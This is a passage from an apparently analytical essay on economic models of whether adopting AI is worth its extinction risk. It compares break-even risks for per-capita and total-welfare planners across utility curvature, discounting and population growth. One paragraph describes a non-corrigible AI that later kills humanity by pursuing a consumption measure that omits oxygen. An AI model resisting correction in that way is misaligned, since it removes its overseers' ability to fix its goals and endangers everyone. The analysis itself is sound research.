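| The gain builds up: utility is 10, then 14 | 11.8% | 21.1% |
| Utility is 12 in both periods, but extinction would come between them | 50% | 25% |
| Utility is 12 in both periods, and period 2 has 6 billion people | 16.7% | 37.5% |

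In the first row, AI raises utility by a fifth in each period, so the possible gain is a fifth of what extinction would destroy, however the periods are weighted. In the second and third rows, the planner who gives more weight to the period with the gain tolerates more risk. In the fourth row, the danger arrives after period 1, and the planners disagree about how much of the total value is still to come. In the last row, AI adds 2 billion people, which only the total planner counts as a benefit.

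Growiec and Prettner assume that growth never ends, so the gains from AI build up and the risks their planner tolerates depend on the discount rate. Because the two planners use different discount rates, their answers appear in different columns of the same table.

A lasting rise in consumption does not quite restore the agreement between the two criteria. Suppose consumption grows at 2 percent a year with or without AI, and a safe AI would permanently double its level. Under log utility, the doubling adds 0.69 to utility every year, while the utility that extinction would destroy keeps rising. At ρ = 3 percent, the per-capita planner accepts a one-time extinction risk of up to 9.4 percent, and a total planner with 1 percent population growth accepts up to 9.0 percent. The two criteria are practically equivalent in this case, because nobody can estimate the risk of extinction to within half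 a percentage point.

The choice of criterion changes the decision only if the actual risk falls between the two break-even risks. When the gain fades, the planners in the table disagree only at risks between 11.8 and 21.1 percent. Both adopt the AI at 5 percent and refuse it at 30 percent. They also agree whenever one plan gives higher expected utility in every year, because changing the weights on the years can't reverse the ranking. If the population is constant and AI doesn't change it, ν makes no difference, whatever the timing of gains and losses.

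A change in population can break the agreement even in Jones's simple model, where everything happens at once. Houlden considers an AI that makes the population grow while it runs, perhaps through better medicine or settlements on other planets. If the population grows at a rate $n_A$ during the run and is constant otherwise, the number of survivors is $N_0 e^{n_A T}$. This factor contains $T$, so it no longer cancels. With a general population weight, the rule becomes

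$$v(c^*) = \frac{g}{\delta - \nu n_A}.$$

For the total planner, each percentage point of population growth offsets one percentage point of extinction hazard. Jones's planner never turns the AI on at a 2 percent annual hazard. If the AI also adds 0.5 percent a year to the population, the total planner acts as if the hazard were 1.5 percent. With log utility, the total planner then runs the AI for almost seven years, accepting a cumulative extinction risk of 12.5 percent, while the per-capita planner still refuses to start. If the AI adds more than 2 percent a year to the population, the total planner never has a reason to turn it off, even though running it long enough makes extinction almost certain.

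## Which criterion is more cautious about an immediate extinction risk?

Neither criterion is more cautious in every case. When the population is growing, a total planner tolerates less extinction risk than a per-capita planner if the value of extra consumption falls quickly as people get richer, and more if it falls slowly. Population growth cancels out of Jones's simple model, where everything happens at once, but it affects the result in his dynamic model, where people get richer year by year.

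### Jones's dynamic model

In Jones's dynamic model, the planner makes a single choice between adopting AI, at a one-time extinction risk δ, and refusing it. Consumption per person grows forever at $g_0$ = 2 percent a year without AI and at $g_{AI}$ = 10 percent with it. Birth and death rates are the same either way. (Jones also considers AI that lowers the death rate, which makes the planner accept far more risk.)

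Jones uses total welfare, so the effective discount rate is $r = \rho - n$. If consumption today equals 1 and γ is above 1, welfare per person alive today is

$$W(g) = \frac{\bar u}{r} - \frac{1}{\gamma - 1} \times \frac{1}{r + (\gamma - 1)g}.$$

The first term is what welfare would be if everyone lived at the upper limit of utility, $\bar u$, from today onward. The second term subtracts the welfare lost because utility is below that limit. Faster growth reduces this loss, at most to zero.

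Take γ = 2, where $\bar u$ is 7, and an effective discount rate of 2 percent. Life at the limit would be worth 7/0.02 = 350. Without AI the shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, which leaves 325. With AI it is 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3, which leaves 341.7. The break-even risk is therefore

$$\delta^* = 1 - \frac{325}{341.7} = 4.9\%.$$

Jones reports this figure in the 2023 working paper, along with 1.9 percent for γ = 3 and 35 percent for γ = 1.01. Jones uses γ = 1.01 to approximate log utility because the formula divides by zero at γ = 1. In slides from August 2025, Jones gives the published article's cut-offs as 33 percent for log utility and "2% or less" for γ of 2 or 3. Houlden describes a later version of the model in which the planner can discount future generations at a different rate from the one people apply to their own lives. This change may explain the lower numbers.

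Putting Jones's value of a year of life, $v$ = 6, into the working paper's formula and simplifying gives a version that also covers log utility:

$$\delta^* = \frac{r\,(g_{AI} - g_0)}{\big[r + (\gamma - 1)g_0\big]\big[v r + g_{AI}(1 + (\gamma - 1)v)\big]}, \qquad \delta^*_{\log} = \frac{g_{AI} - g_0}{v r + g_{AI}}.$$

A per-capita planner can use the same formulas with $r = \rho$. We can't calculate how much this would change Jones's published cut-offs, because he sets the death rate to 1 percent and ρ minus the birth rate to 1 percent without giving ρ and the birth rate separately. If ρ is 2 percent and the birth rate is 1 percent, the population is constant and both planners accept a 4.9 percent risk at γ = 2. If ρ is 3 percent and the birth rate is 2 percent, the population grows by 1 percent a year and the planners disagree.

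### The same gamble under both criteria

Suppose ρ is 3 percent and n is 1 percent. The per-capita planner then discounts average utility at ρ, or 3 percent, and the total planner discounts it at ρ − n, or 2 percent. Everything else is as in Jones.

| γ | Break-even risk, per-capita | Break-even risk, total | More cautious planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 28.6% | 36.4% | Per-capita |
| 1.2 | 17.6% | 19.6% | Per-capita |
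| 1.5 | 10.3% | 10.3% | Almost no difference |
| 2 | 5.5% | 4.9% | Total |
| 3 | 2.3% | 1.9% | Total |

If γ is 2 and the actual risk is 5.2 percent, only the per-capita planner adopts the AI. With log utility and a risk of 32 percent, only the total planner does. So changing the criterion can reverse the decision, even with the same growth rates and extinction risk.

When γ = 2, the planners disagree about adoption, but both are nearly indifferent. At a risk of 5.2 percent, adoption raises expected per-capita welfare by about 0.3 percent and lowers expected total welfare by about the same percentage. The disagreement is larger under log utility. At a risk of 32 percent, adoption lowers per-capita welfare by 4.8 percent and raises total welfare by 6.9 percent.

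### Why the order reverses

Humanity loses all the utility in the AI future if the gamble fails, but gains only the part that AI added if it succeeds. The next table shows the added part as a share of each year's utility in the AI future.

| Years after adoption | Log utility | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| 50 | 36% | 13% | 5% |
| 100 | 50% | 9% | 2% |
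| 200 | 62% | 3% | 0.3% |

The break-even risk is an average of these yearly shares, weighted by each year's discounted utility in the AI future. The total planner discounts at the lower rate, so it puts more weight on distant years. Those years have the largest shares under log utility, which raises the average, and the smallest shares with γ = 2, which lowers it.

A century after adoption, people with AI are about 3,000 times as rich as they would have been without it. With γ = 2, this adds little utility, because utility can't exceed 7 and 2 percent growth alone would have brought it to 6.86 by then. The utility advantage from AI fades as the slower economy approaches the same limit, even though its consumption never catches up. Extinction would still cost almost 7 units of utility every year. Under log utility, AI's advantage grows by 0.08 units a year without end.

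If the shares were the same in every year, the weights wouldn't matter, as in the earlier examples where the options differ only in scale. Ord shows in *Robust Longterm Comparisons* that in such cases the two criteria agree for any discount rate, population path or background risk of extinction, as long as AI doesn't change the population or the later risk. But faster growth doesn't multiply utility by a constant factor, so Ord's result doesn't cover it.

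The γ = 2 result also depends on the upper limit staying at 7. In a footnote, Houlden reports an objection from the economist Philip Trammell: new medicines, foods and devices may give very rich people in the future a better life than any amount of money could buy today. The limit would then rise over time. If it rises by 0.01 a year with AI, reaching 8 after a century, and stays at 7 without AI, then at γ = 2 the total planner accepts a risk of 11.4 percent and the per-capita planner 9.9 percent. Even this slow rise makes the total planner the less cautious of the two.

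### Where the two planners agree

The crossing point in the main example is at γ = 1.47, where both planners accept a risk of 10.8 percent. The forum writer harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, puts people's measured curvature at around 1.5, without citing a source. If that is right, the criteria practically agree in this example. More generally, two effective discount rates $r_1$ and $r_2$ give the same break-even risk when

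$$r_1 r_2 = g_0\, g_{AI}\,(\gamma - 1)\left(\frac{1}{v} + \gamma - 1\right).$$

The planner with the lower rate is more cautious if the product of the two rates is smaller than the right-hand side, and less cautious if it is larger. Under log utility the right-hand side is zero, so the planner with the lower rate is always less cautious.

The total planner can accept more risk even when utility has an upper limit. At γ = 1.2, utility approaches its limit so slowly as consumption grows that the total planner still accepts more risk. At γ = 2, the total planner can also become less cautious than the per-capita planner if both are impatient enough. With ρ = 6 percent and n = 1 percent, the total planner accepts a 5.71 percent risk and the per-capita planner accepts 5.66 percent. At such rates, the early decades count most toward welfare, and AI's advantage is still growing during the first 20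 years.

Growiec and Prettner conclude from their model that only utility without an upper limit can overturn their cautious result. Jones's model has no such sharp cutoff. At γ = 1.2, where utility is still bounded, both planners would accept roughly a one-in-five chance of extinction for 10 percent growth. The two models make different assumptions about growth, so the comparison doesn't refute Growiec and Prettner's conclusion, but it suggests that how fast utility approaches its limit matters more than whether a limit exists.

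Jones also considers a singularity, which in his model means infinite consumption from the first day. Utility reaches its limit immediately, so AI's advantage is largest at the start and shrinks as the economy without AI approaches the same limit. With γ = 2, the per-capita planner accepts a risk of 8.6 percent and the total planner 7.1 percent. The total planner is more cautious at every γ above 1. Houlden explains this kind of effect by noting that future generations would be richer even without AI, so giving the future more weight raises the value of refusing AI by a larger proportion than it raises the value of a singularity. With log utility or less curvature, both planners would accept any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing.

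In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones says that 10 percent growth "would be just as good as a singularity". At γ = 2, this is nearly true of total welfare, which is 341.7 with 10 percent growth and 350 with a singularity. It is less true of the gain from AI, because welfare would be 325 without AI, so 10 percent growth provides only two-thirds of the gain that a singularity would. The total planner's break-even risk is therefore 4.9 percent with 10 percent growth and 7.1 percent with a singularity.

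### A shrinking population

If the population shrinks by 0.5 percent a year, the total planner discounts average utility at 3.5 percent instead of 2 percent. The per-capita planner's figures don't change.

| γ | Break-even risk, per-capita | Break-even risk, total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 28.6% | 25.8% |
| 1.5 | 10.3% | 10.2% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 2.5% |

This reverses the order found with a growing population. Under log utility, the total planner is more cautious than the per-capita planner because later years, when AI's advantage is greatest, contain fewer people. At γ = 2, the total planner is less cautious because there are also fewer people who would gain little from AI. The crossing point rises to γ = 1.65.

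The gap at γ = 2 is also much smaller than before. The planners disagree only if the actual risk is between 5.45 and 5.59 percent, and no estimate of AI risk is nearly that precise. The gap is smaller partly because the population changes half as fast as in the growing case. Also, when γ is 2, the break-even risk is almost flat between discount rates of 3 and 3.5 percent, and it stops rising at a discount rate of about 4.8 percent.

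### How large the effect is

In the main example, switching from per-capita to total welfare raises the break-even risk by 8 percentage points under log utility and lowers it by 0.6 points at γ = 2. Changing γ has a much larger effect. Going from log utility to γ = 2 lowers the break-even risk from 28.6 to 5.5 percent for the per-capita planner and from 36.4 to 4.9 percent for the total-welfare planner.

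The value of life can also matter as much as the criterion. Jones values a year of life at 6 years of consumption, but this is only a rounded estimate. Using 5 instead raises the total planner's break-even risk at γ = 2 from 4.9 to 5.7 percent, a bigger change than switching to per-capita welfare would make.

The criterion matters much more when population growth is close to the rate of time preference. With ρ = 1 percent and n = 0.9 percent, the total planner's effective discount rate is only 0.1 percent:

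| γ | Break-even risk, per-capita | Break-even risk, total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 50% | 75.5% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 0.5% |

As the effective rate falls toward zero, the break-even risk goes to zero for any γ above 1. Jones makes this point about a singularity and links it to the longtermist concern for everyone who might live in the future. On this argument, no one-time risk is worth taking, because an endless future is at stake and even infinite consumption adds only a finite amount of utility to each year. Under log utility with 10 percent growth, the break-even risk instead approaches 80 percent. A planner who gives great weight to future people might therefore refuse almost any risk or accept a very high one, depending on how much those people would benefit from being richer.

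Jones's conclusion also cautions that his planner treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, while many people feel that extinction is worse. A per-capita planner would also rank extinction as worse, but only because deaths that leave the survivors equally well off don't lower per-capita welfare. For the total planner, both disasters bring the same expected loss of welfare as long as the birth rate stays the same, because the deaths then leave the population a tenth smaller in every later year.

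### What two forum posts add

Houlden's post and harsimony's both extend Jones's models, and neither compares the two criteria. But some of their results bear on the comparison.

Houlden asks whether a six-month pause would be worthwhile if it made AI safer. In his example, AI brings 30 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, and the pause cuts that risk by a twentieth or a tenth. The pause raises welfare only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the cut is a tenth. The change in welfare ranges from a loss of around 0.4 percent to a gain of 3.27 percent. He also calculates the best length of pause and finds that a lower discount rate favours a longer one, though he later corrected the code behind his table of these results because it had missed some of the best pauses.

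Population growth lowers the total planner's effective discount rate, which suggests that this planner would be more willing to wait than the per-capita planner. Jones's dynamic model gives the same answer. Suppose adoption now carries a 2 percent extinction risk, and a year of safety work would reduce it while the economy keeps growing at 2 percent. With ρ = 3 percent and n = 1 percent, a year's delay is worthwhile if it removes at least this much risk:

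| γ | Per-capita | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 0.81 points | 0.70 points |
| 2 | 0.21 points | 0.16 points |

The total planner requires a smaller reduction in both rows. Waiting a year only postpones the benefits of AI, and the total planner minds the delay less because it discounts less. So under log utility, the total planner accepts more risk than the per-capita planner if the only choice is between AI now and no AI ever, but is also more willing to wait for safer AI. Ord stresses that a high break-even risk does not justify taking the risk if a slower and more careful route leads to the same technology.

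harsimony keeps total welfare and lets AI raise the rate of population growth. The acceptable risk then rises in a straight line with that rate, until the planner accepts almost certain extinction. If AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent, the acceptable risk is 52 percent. To make the planner less reckless, harsimony replaces the headcount with weights that grow more slowly. The logarithm of the population gives 36 percent, and a more sharply curved function gives 8 percent.

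These weights resemble a population weight ν between 0 and 1, but the logarithm makes the answer depend on the unit used to count people. harsimony sets today's population to 1 to simplify the formula. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so people alive today get no weight, and doubling the growth rate doubles the value of a future with constant utility. If the count starts at 8 billion instead, doubling the growth rate raises that value by only about 1.4 percent at ρ = 3 percent. With $N^\nu$ the unit cancels, just as the size of today's population does.

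The 8 percent figure is easier to interpret because harsimony's curved function is already almost flat at today's population. Additional people add almost nothing, so the planner in effect follows the per-capita criterion. The remaining gain comes from higher consumption, which harsimony takes to be infinite. The result is close to the 8.6 percent risk that a per-capita planner with γ = 2 and ρ = 3 percent would accept for a singularity.

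## Does it matter whether extinction would come at once or later?

The break-even risks in Jones's dynamic model apply to extinction at the moment the planner adopts AI. Growiec and Prettner also consider extinction decades later, and under log utility this reverses the effect of the discount rate. A planner who gives more weight to the future accepts a higher risk of immediate extinction but, if extinction is certain, wants it to come later. When the population is growing, the total planner gives more weight to the future than the per-capita planner, so which criterion is more cautious can depend on when extinction would happen.

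There are reasons to expect a delay. An AI whose goals conflict with human survival from the start might kill everyone as soon as it takes control. But an AI whose goals suit people at first could become lethal later if it resists correction, a property Growiec and Prettner call non-corrigibility. In one of their examples, the AI maximizes a measure of consumption that leaves out something people need, such as oxygen. People stay alive only until the AI can produce everything in that measure without oxygen.

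The planner again compares 1.75 percent growth under human control with 5 to 40 percent after an AI takeover. Growiec and Prettner consider 20 to 30 percent plausible because computing power has grown at about that pace, and they argue that an economy can keep up with it only if humans, who are slow to decide, no longer make the decisions. They report results for discount rates of 0.2, 1, 3 and 5 percent, each of which can be read as a value of ρ − νn.

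### Two limits under log utility

With log utility and 30 percent growth, Growiec and Prettner find these limits:

| Effective discount rate | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88% | 267 years |
| 1% | 69% | 85 years |
| 3% | 45% | 42 years |
| 5% | 34% | 30 years |

At a 3 percent discount rate, the planner in this model would accept certain extinction in 42 years. By then, people would be about 300,000 times as rich as today, and their yearly utility would have more than doubled. These gains are enough to make up for losing all the later years, which the planner heavily discounts.

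Now suppose ρ is 3 percent and the population grows by 1 percent a year. The per-capita planner uses the 3 percent row. The total planner needs a 2 percent row, which the published formulas give if the logarithm of today's consumption is about 10.8, as before. This planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of up to 55 percent but rejects certain extinction at any date before year 55.

Each planner therefore adopts a dangerous AI that the other refuses. The first AI has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone immediately. The total planner adopts it because it raises total welfare by 11 percent, while the per-capita planner refuses it because it lowers per-capita welfare by 9 percent. The second AI is certain to kill everyone in year 50. It raises per-capita welfare by 13 percent and lowers total welfare by 7 percent, so only the per-capita planner adopts it.

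Patience makes the immediate gamble more attractive because AI's advantage keeps growing, as in Jones's model with log utility. If extinction instead comes at a fixed later date, the planner is certain to get the good years first and loses only what comes after. Patience then makes the loss larger relative to the gain.

### A gamble that comes due later

Most real worries about AI fall somewhere between these cases: extinction is possible but not certain, and it would take some time. Suppose it happens with probability $q$ in year $T$, and not at all otherwise. Adopting AI adds $(g_{AI} - g_0)t$ to log utility in year $t$, and the planner stands to lose all the utility after year $T$. Setting the expected loss equal to the gain, with $r$ as the effective discount rate and $C_0$ as consumption today, gives

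$$q^*(T) = \frac{e^{rT}\,(g_{AI} - g_0)}{r \ln C_0 + g_{AI}(1 + rT)}.$$

At $T = 0$ this is the same as the log-utility formula for Jones's model, with $\ln C_0$ as the value of a year of life. When $q^*$ reaches 1, the planner accepts even certain extinction at that date. In the example with ρ = 3 percent and n = 1 percent, the highest acceptable probabilities are:

| When extinction would come | Per-capita | Total |
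|---|---|---|
| At once | 45% | 55% |
| Year 10 | 54% | 60% |
| Year 24 | 69% | 69% |
| Year 40 | 95% | 83% |
| Year 50 | Any | 94% |
| Year 60 | Any | Any |

The order switches after about 24 years, but the dividing line depends on the discount rate. Growiec and Prettner report a case with log utility, 5 percent growth under AI and a possible extinction in year 50 (plus a negligible immediate risk). The acceptable probability of extinction is 47 percent at a discount rate of 0.2 percent, falls to 29 percent at a rate of 1 percent, and then rises to 33 and 56 percent at rates of 3 and 5 percent. A planner who discounts at 0.2 percent a year treats extinction 50 years away almost as if it were immediate.

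The contrast becomes extreme when the utility function is less curved. With γ = 0.7, 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, the AI future has infinite value if humanity survives, so the planner accepts any immediate extinction risk short of certainty. But the same planner rejects an AI that is certain to end humanity in less than 20 years.

### Why the limits are so low at γ = 1.5

Growiec and Prettner prefer a curvature of 1.5, which they consider realistic. At a 3 percent discount rate and 30 percent growth, the highest acceptable immediate risk is then only 0.28 percent, and certain extinction is unacceptable before year 196. (One sentence in their paper gives the first limit as 0.0028 percent, apparently because 0.0028 is the same number written as a fraction.)

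Population growth no longer makes the total planner more willing to accept an immediate risk of extinction. At ρ = 3 percent and n = 1 percent, the two planners accept nearly the same risk, 0.27 percent for the total planner and 0.28 percent for the per-capita planner. But the total planner would want certain extinction delayed until year 296, a century later than the per-capita planner would.

The low limits come largely from the scale on which the model measures consumption. The utility function is

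$$u(C) = 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{C}}\right)$$

when γ = 1.5. Utility never exceeds 2, and today's consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence already puts it at 1.991, or 99.5 percent of the maximum. However rich AI makes people, it can raise a year's utility by no more than half a percent, and no planner would risk more than that to get it.

Such a scale implies an enormous value of life. A year of life is worth $2(\sqrt{C} - 1)$ years of consumption in this model, which comes to 432 years of consumption today. Jones's estimate is 6. To match that estimate, consumption today would have to be 16 times subsistence instead of 47,000 times. This has a drastic effect on the limits:

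| Value of a year of life | Immediate risk, per-capita | Immediate risk, total | Certain extinction, per-capita | Certain extinction, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 432 years of consumption | 0.28% | 0.27% | Year 196 | Year 296 |
| 6 years of consumption | 15.8% | 14.9% | Year 63 | Year 97 |

For immediate risks, the scale therefore matters far more than the welfare criterion. Growiec and Prettner cite a group of skilled forecasters, known as superforecasters, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.38 percent. If that risk were immediate, it would exceed both planners' limits in the first row and fall well below both in the second. Under log utility the scale is less of a problem, because the implied value of a year of life is 10.8. Reducing that value to 6 would raise the per-capita planner's limit from 45 to 59 percent.

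Faster growth can't rescue the gamble when utility is so close to its maximum. Raising AI growth from 5 to 40 percent a year raises the acceptable immediate risk from 9 to 53 percent under log utility, but only from 0.11 to 0.30 percent at γ = 1.5. (Both comparisons use the 3 percent rate. At the 1 percent rate, the published table lists 0.17 percent for 5 percent growth, a repeat of the entry for 10 percent growth. The formula gives 0.11 percent, which agrees with a neighbouring table that adds a tiny later risk.)

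### Hazards that grow with consumption

Growiec and Prettner also consider extinction with no fixed date, modelled as a yearly hazard that rises as AI makes people richer. The causes are pollution, more powerful weapons or the strain of living without agency in an automated world. In one version, the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption. Since consumption grows exponentially, the hazard rises by the same amount each year, and humanity is certain to die out eventually.

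With nearly log utility, 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, the planner is indifferent about AI if the hazard starts at 0.9 percent a year and reaches 2.2 percent after 50 years. With 1 percent population growth, the limit for a planner who maximizes total welfare is lower, starting at about 0.7 percent and reaching 1.7 percent. At γ = 1.5, the published limit is too close to zero for the computer to distinguish it from zero.

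In another version the hazard approaches a ceiling. The highest acceptable ceilings, again with 30 percent growth, are:

| Effective discount rate | Log utility | γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.06% a year | 0.0022% a year |
| 3% | 1.65% a year | 0.0088% a year |

A constant hazard of 1.65 percent a year gives humanity about 60 more years on average, and a hazard of 1.06 percent gives it 94. The hazard in this version is almost constant because, with consumption at 47,000, the formula puts the hazard at about nine-tenths of its ceiling on the first day, and most of the remaining rise happens within two or three years.

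The same scale explains why the ceilings at γ = 1.5 are so low. If a year of life were worth 6 years of consumption, a per-capita planner with ρ = 3 percent would accept a constant hazard of about 0.54 percent a year, and a total planner who expects 1 percent population growth would accept 0.34 percent. This gap is proportionally much wider than the one between 15.8 and 14.9 percent for an immediate risk. Its direction also doesn't depend on curvature. For certain extinction at a later date and for a hazard with a ceiling, Growiec and Prettner find that a lower discount rate makes the planner more cautious at every value of γ they try, whenever both options have finite value.

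### When safety spending responds

Growiec and Prettner make the strong assumption that the hazard keeps rising while nobody reacts. They defend it for an AI that has locked in its goals before anyone notices the danger. Their formula adapts one by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who reach much more hopeful conclusions because the planner in their model can spend resources on safety.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, let technology $A$ set the highest possible level of consumption. The planner allows people to consume only a fraction $x$ of it and gives up the rest for safety, by banning dangerous production methods, for example, or by paying for pandemic detection. Consumption and the yearly hazard are

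$$C = A x, \qquad \delta = \bar\delta\, A^{\alpha} x^{\beta}.$$

Better technology makes the world more dangerous if $x$ stays the same. But β is larger than α, so the planner can always make the world safer by holding consumption steady and spending all the gains from new technology on safety.

The planner maximizes discounted expected utility,

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\, S(t)\, u(C(t))\, dt,$$

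with no headcount in the formula. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain in a footnote that readers can take the population as fixed. Or they can assume total welfare with a population growing at rate $n$, in which case the ρ in the formula is what remains after subtracting $n$ from the planner's actual discount rate.

What does the planner do? Consuming 1 percent more adds $C^{1-\gamma}$ hundredths of a unit of utility. It also raises the hazard by β percent, which puts more of the future at risk. Let $V$ be the expected discounted value of that future. Once it is worth spending anything on safety, the planner balances the two:

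$$C^{1-\gamma} = \beta\, \delta\, V.$$

If γ is above 1, the left side shrinks as people get richer, while $V$ grows towards an upper limit, so the hazard δ must eventually fall towards zero. Before that, while people are poor, the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the idea that pollution first rises and then falls as countries grow rich.

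High curvature thus has opposite effects in the two papers, although in both it makes extra consumption worth little compared with survival. The planner in *The Economics of p(doom)* therefore refuses AI, while the planner in *Existential Risk and Growth* spends so much on safety that humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard falls too slowly or stops falling, and catastrophe is certain in the long run.

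Whether lasting survival is possible doesn't depend on the discount rate, as long as a best plan exists at that rate. The population weight ν therefore can't determine whether it is possible, but it can change the probability of survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use γ = 1.5, α = 1 and β = 2 in a simulation. With these values, lowering the effective discount rate from 3 to 2 percent, as 1 percent population growth would do for a total planner, raises the upper limit of $V$ by half. Once $V$ is near that limit, the total planner keeps the hazard 28 percent lower than the per-capita planner would with the same technology. The per-capita planner would need about 80 more years of 2 percent growth to reach the same hazard.

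### Does a larger future population favour speed or restraint?

The hazard in this model depends on the level of technology, so faster growth means less time at each dangerous level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this "state risk". They prove that, if γ is above 1, speeding up technology lowers the total risk over all time. If technology stopped advancing, the hazard would stay constant, and any constant hazard above zero eventually leads to extinction.

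In one simulation, consumption could grow at 2 percent a year, the present risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. If technology suddenly jumps ahead by ten years, that chance rises by about 0.7 percentage points.

A large future population seems to strengthen the case for the jump, since more people benefit if humanity lasts, but the jump takes a long time to improve the odds of survival. The hazard in the simulation is still rising today and starts to fall only after about 25 years, so a jump initially brings humanity closer to the peak. A rough calculation from the same parameters suggests that the jump would make humanity less likely to survive to any given date in the next hundred years or so, and more likely to survive to later dates.

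At a discount rate of 2 or 3 percent, those hundred years contain most of the value. Both planners would still favour the jump, but for making people richer sooner rather than for making humanity safer. The long-run gain in survival becomes the main reason only for a planner with a much lower rate, such as a total planner who expects population growth close to ρ.

A jump might also carry its own extinction risk. Suppose consumption grows at 2 percent a year, a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, and γ is 1.5. In exchange for a permanent ten-year lead in consumption, the per-capita planner would accept a one-time extinction risk of 2.1 percent at ρ = 3 percent. The total planner, with 1 percent population growth, would accept 1.9 percent. Population growth makes the total planner slightly more cautious here because the benefit of the lead fades with time, while the loss from extinction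 does not.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the danger from developing technology, rather than from having it, "transition risk". In their model, the hazard depends on the speed of development raised to a power ζ. If ζ = 1 and safety policy never changes, speed has no effect on total risk, because each new technology carries the same danger whether it arrives early or late. Jones's AI gamble is of this kind, and the only way to avoid the danger is never to develop the technology. Faster development increases total risk if ζ is above 1 and reduces it if ζ is below 1.

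Acceleration can lower total risk in more cases when the planner responds to danger. With the simulation's values of β and γ, a brief acceleration does so if ζ is below 5 and safety spending has already begun. This high threshold depends on the assumption that one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works that way, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge. They also assume that the planner always chooses the best policy, and a sufficiently bad and lasting policy failure could reverse their results.

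The revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) finds that the risk-minimizing growth rate is typically positive and may be high. A passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), by the business newsletter 2PM, adds that transition risk can make this rate finite, but that it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. This does not support the general argument against slowing down that 2PM draws from it, because actual growth could be above the risk-minimizing rate, which nobody has measured.

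Below the risk-minimizing rate, faster growth raises both consumption and the chance of long-run survival. Above it, the planner has to trade consumption against survival. If γ is above 1, a planner who cares more about distant people then has reason to go slower, as in the example of the ten-year lead. A larger future population is therefore a reason to speed up growth that is below the risk-minimizing rate and to slow growth that is above it.

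A larger population may also make the world more dangerous, whatever weight the planner gives the additional people. Aschenbrenner (2019), an early version of *Existential Risk and Growth* written before Trammell became a co-author, uses per-capita welfare and a growing population. It notes that counting the additional people would be equivalent to lowering ρ. In its model, the hazard depends on total consumption and total safety spending, because the danger from carbon emissions or nuclear weapons depends on their total amount. If consumption raises the hazard more strongly than safety spending lowers it, a larger population raises the hazard even when consumption and safety spending per person stay the same. For example, if the exponent on consumption exceeds the exponent on safety spending by 0.2, doubling the population would raise the hazard by about 15 percent.

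In Aschenbrenner's model, population growth also supplies the researchers who produce new ideas, and long-run growth in consumption and safety depends on population growth. The number of people therefore affects how fast technology advances and how dangerous it becomes, even when the planner maximizes per-capita welfare and gives no weight to population size.

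## What happens when AI itself changes how many people live?

An AI that cures diseases, leads people to have fewer children or creates digital minds would change the size of the future population. The planner then can't use the same effective discount rate $\rho - \nu n$ for futures with and without AI. If the population grows at a rate $n_0$ without AI and $n_{AI}$ with it, the planner discounts average utility at $\rho - \nu n_0$ without AI and at $\rho - \nu n_{AI}$ with it.

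This matters even if AI makes nobody richer. With constant utility $u$, refusing AI is worth $u/(\rho - \nu n_0)$ per person alive today and adopting it is worth $u/(\rho - \nu n_{AI})$ if humanity survives. The break-even risk is therefore

$$\delta^* = \frac{\nu\,(n_{AI} - n_0)}{\rho - \nu n_0}.$$

If ρ is 2 percent and AI raises population growth from zero to 0.5 percent a year, the total planner accepts a 25 percent risk of extinction for the sake of the extra people alone, while the per-capita planner accepts none.

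### Jones's experiment with longer lives

In Jones's dynamic model, population growth equals the birth rate $b$ minus the death rate $m$. He supposes that AI halves the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The birth rate stays the same, with ρ − b set at 1 percent. His total planner therefore discounts average utility at 2 percent without AI and at 1.5 percent with it. The break-even risks are:

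| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Singularity, same death rate | Singularity, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, the lower death rate raises welfare with AI from 341.7 to 458, while welfare without AI stays at 325, so the planner would accept a 29 percent risk of extinction. Very little of that 29 percent is due to faster consumption growth. If AI halved the death rate but left growth at 2 percent, the planner would still accept a risk of 25.8 percent.

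Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk. At γ = 2, a year's utility has an upper limit that makes extra wealth matter little, but this limit doesn't restrict how many years people live.

Mortality gains also reverse how the acceptable risk changes when the planner cares more about the future. Jones models this by lowering ρ − b to −0.45 percent, and assumes a singularity. If the death rate is unchanged, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because more of the future is at stake. If the death rate halves, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4 to 91.2 percent, and at γ = 3 it is still 91.0 percent.

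The effective discount rates in this case are 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it. Half of the value of the AI future then comes more than 1,386 years from now, by which time the population would be 1,024 times today's. The 90 percent figures depend on growth continuing for that long.

### Longer lives or more people?

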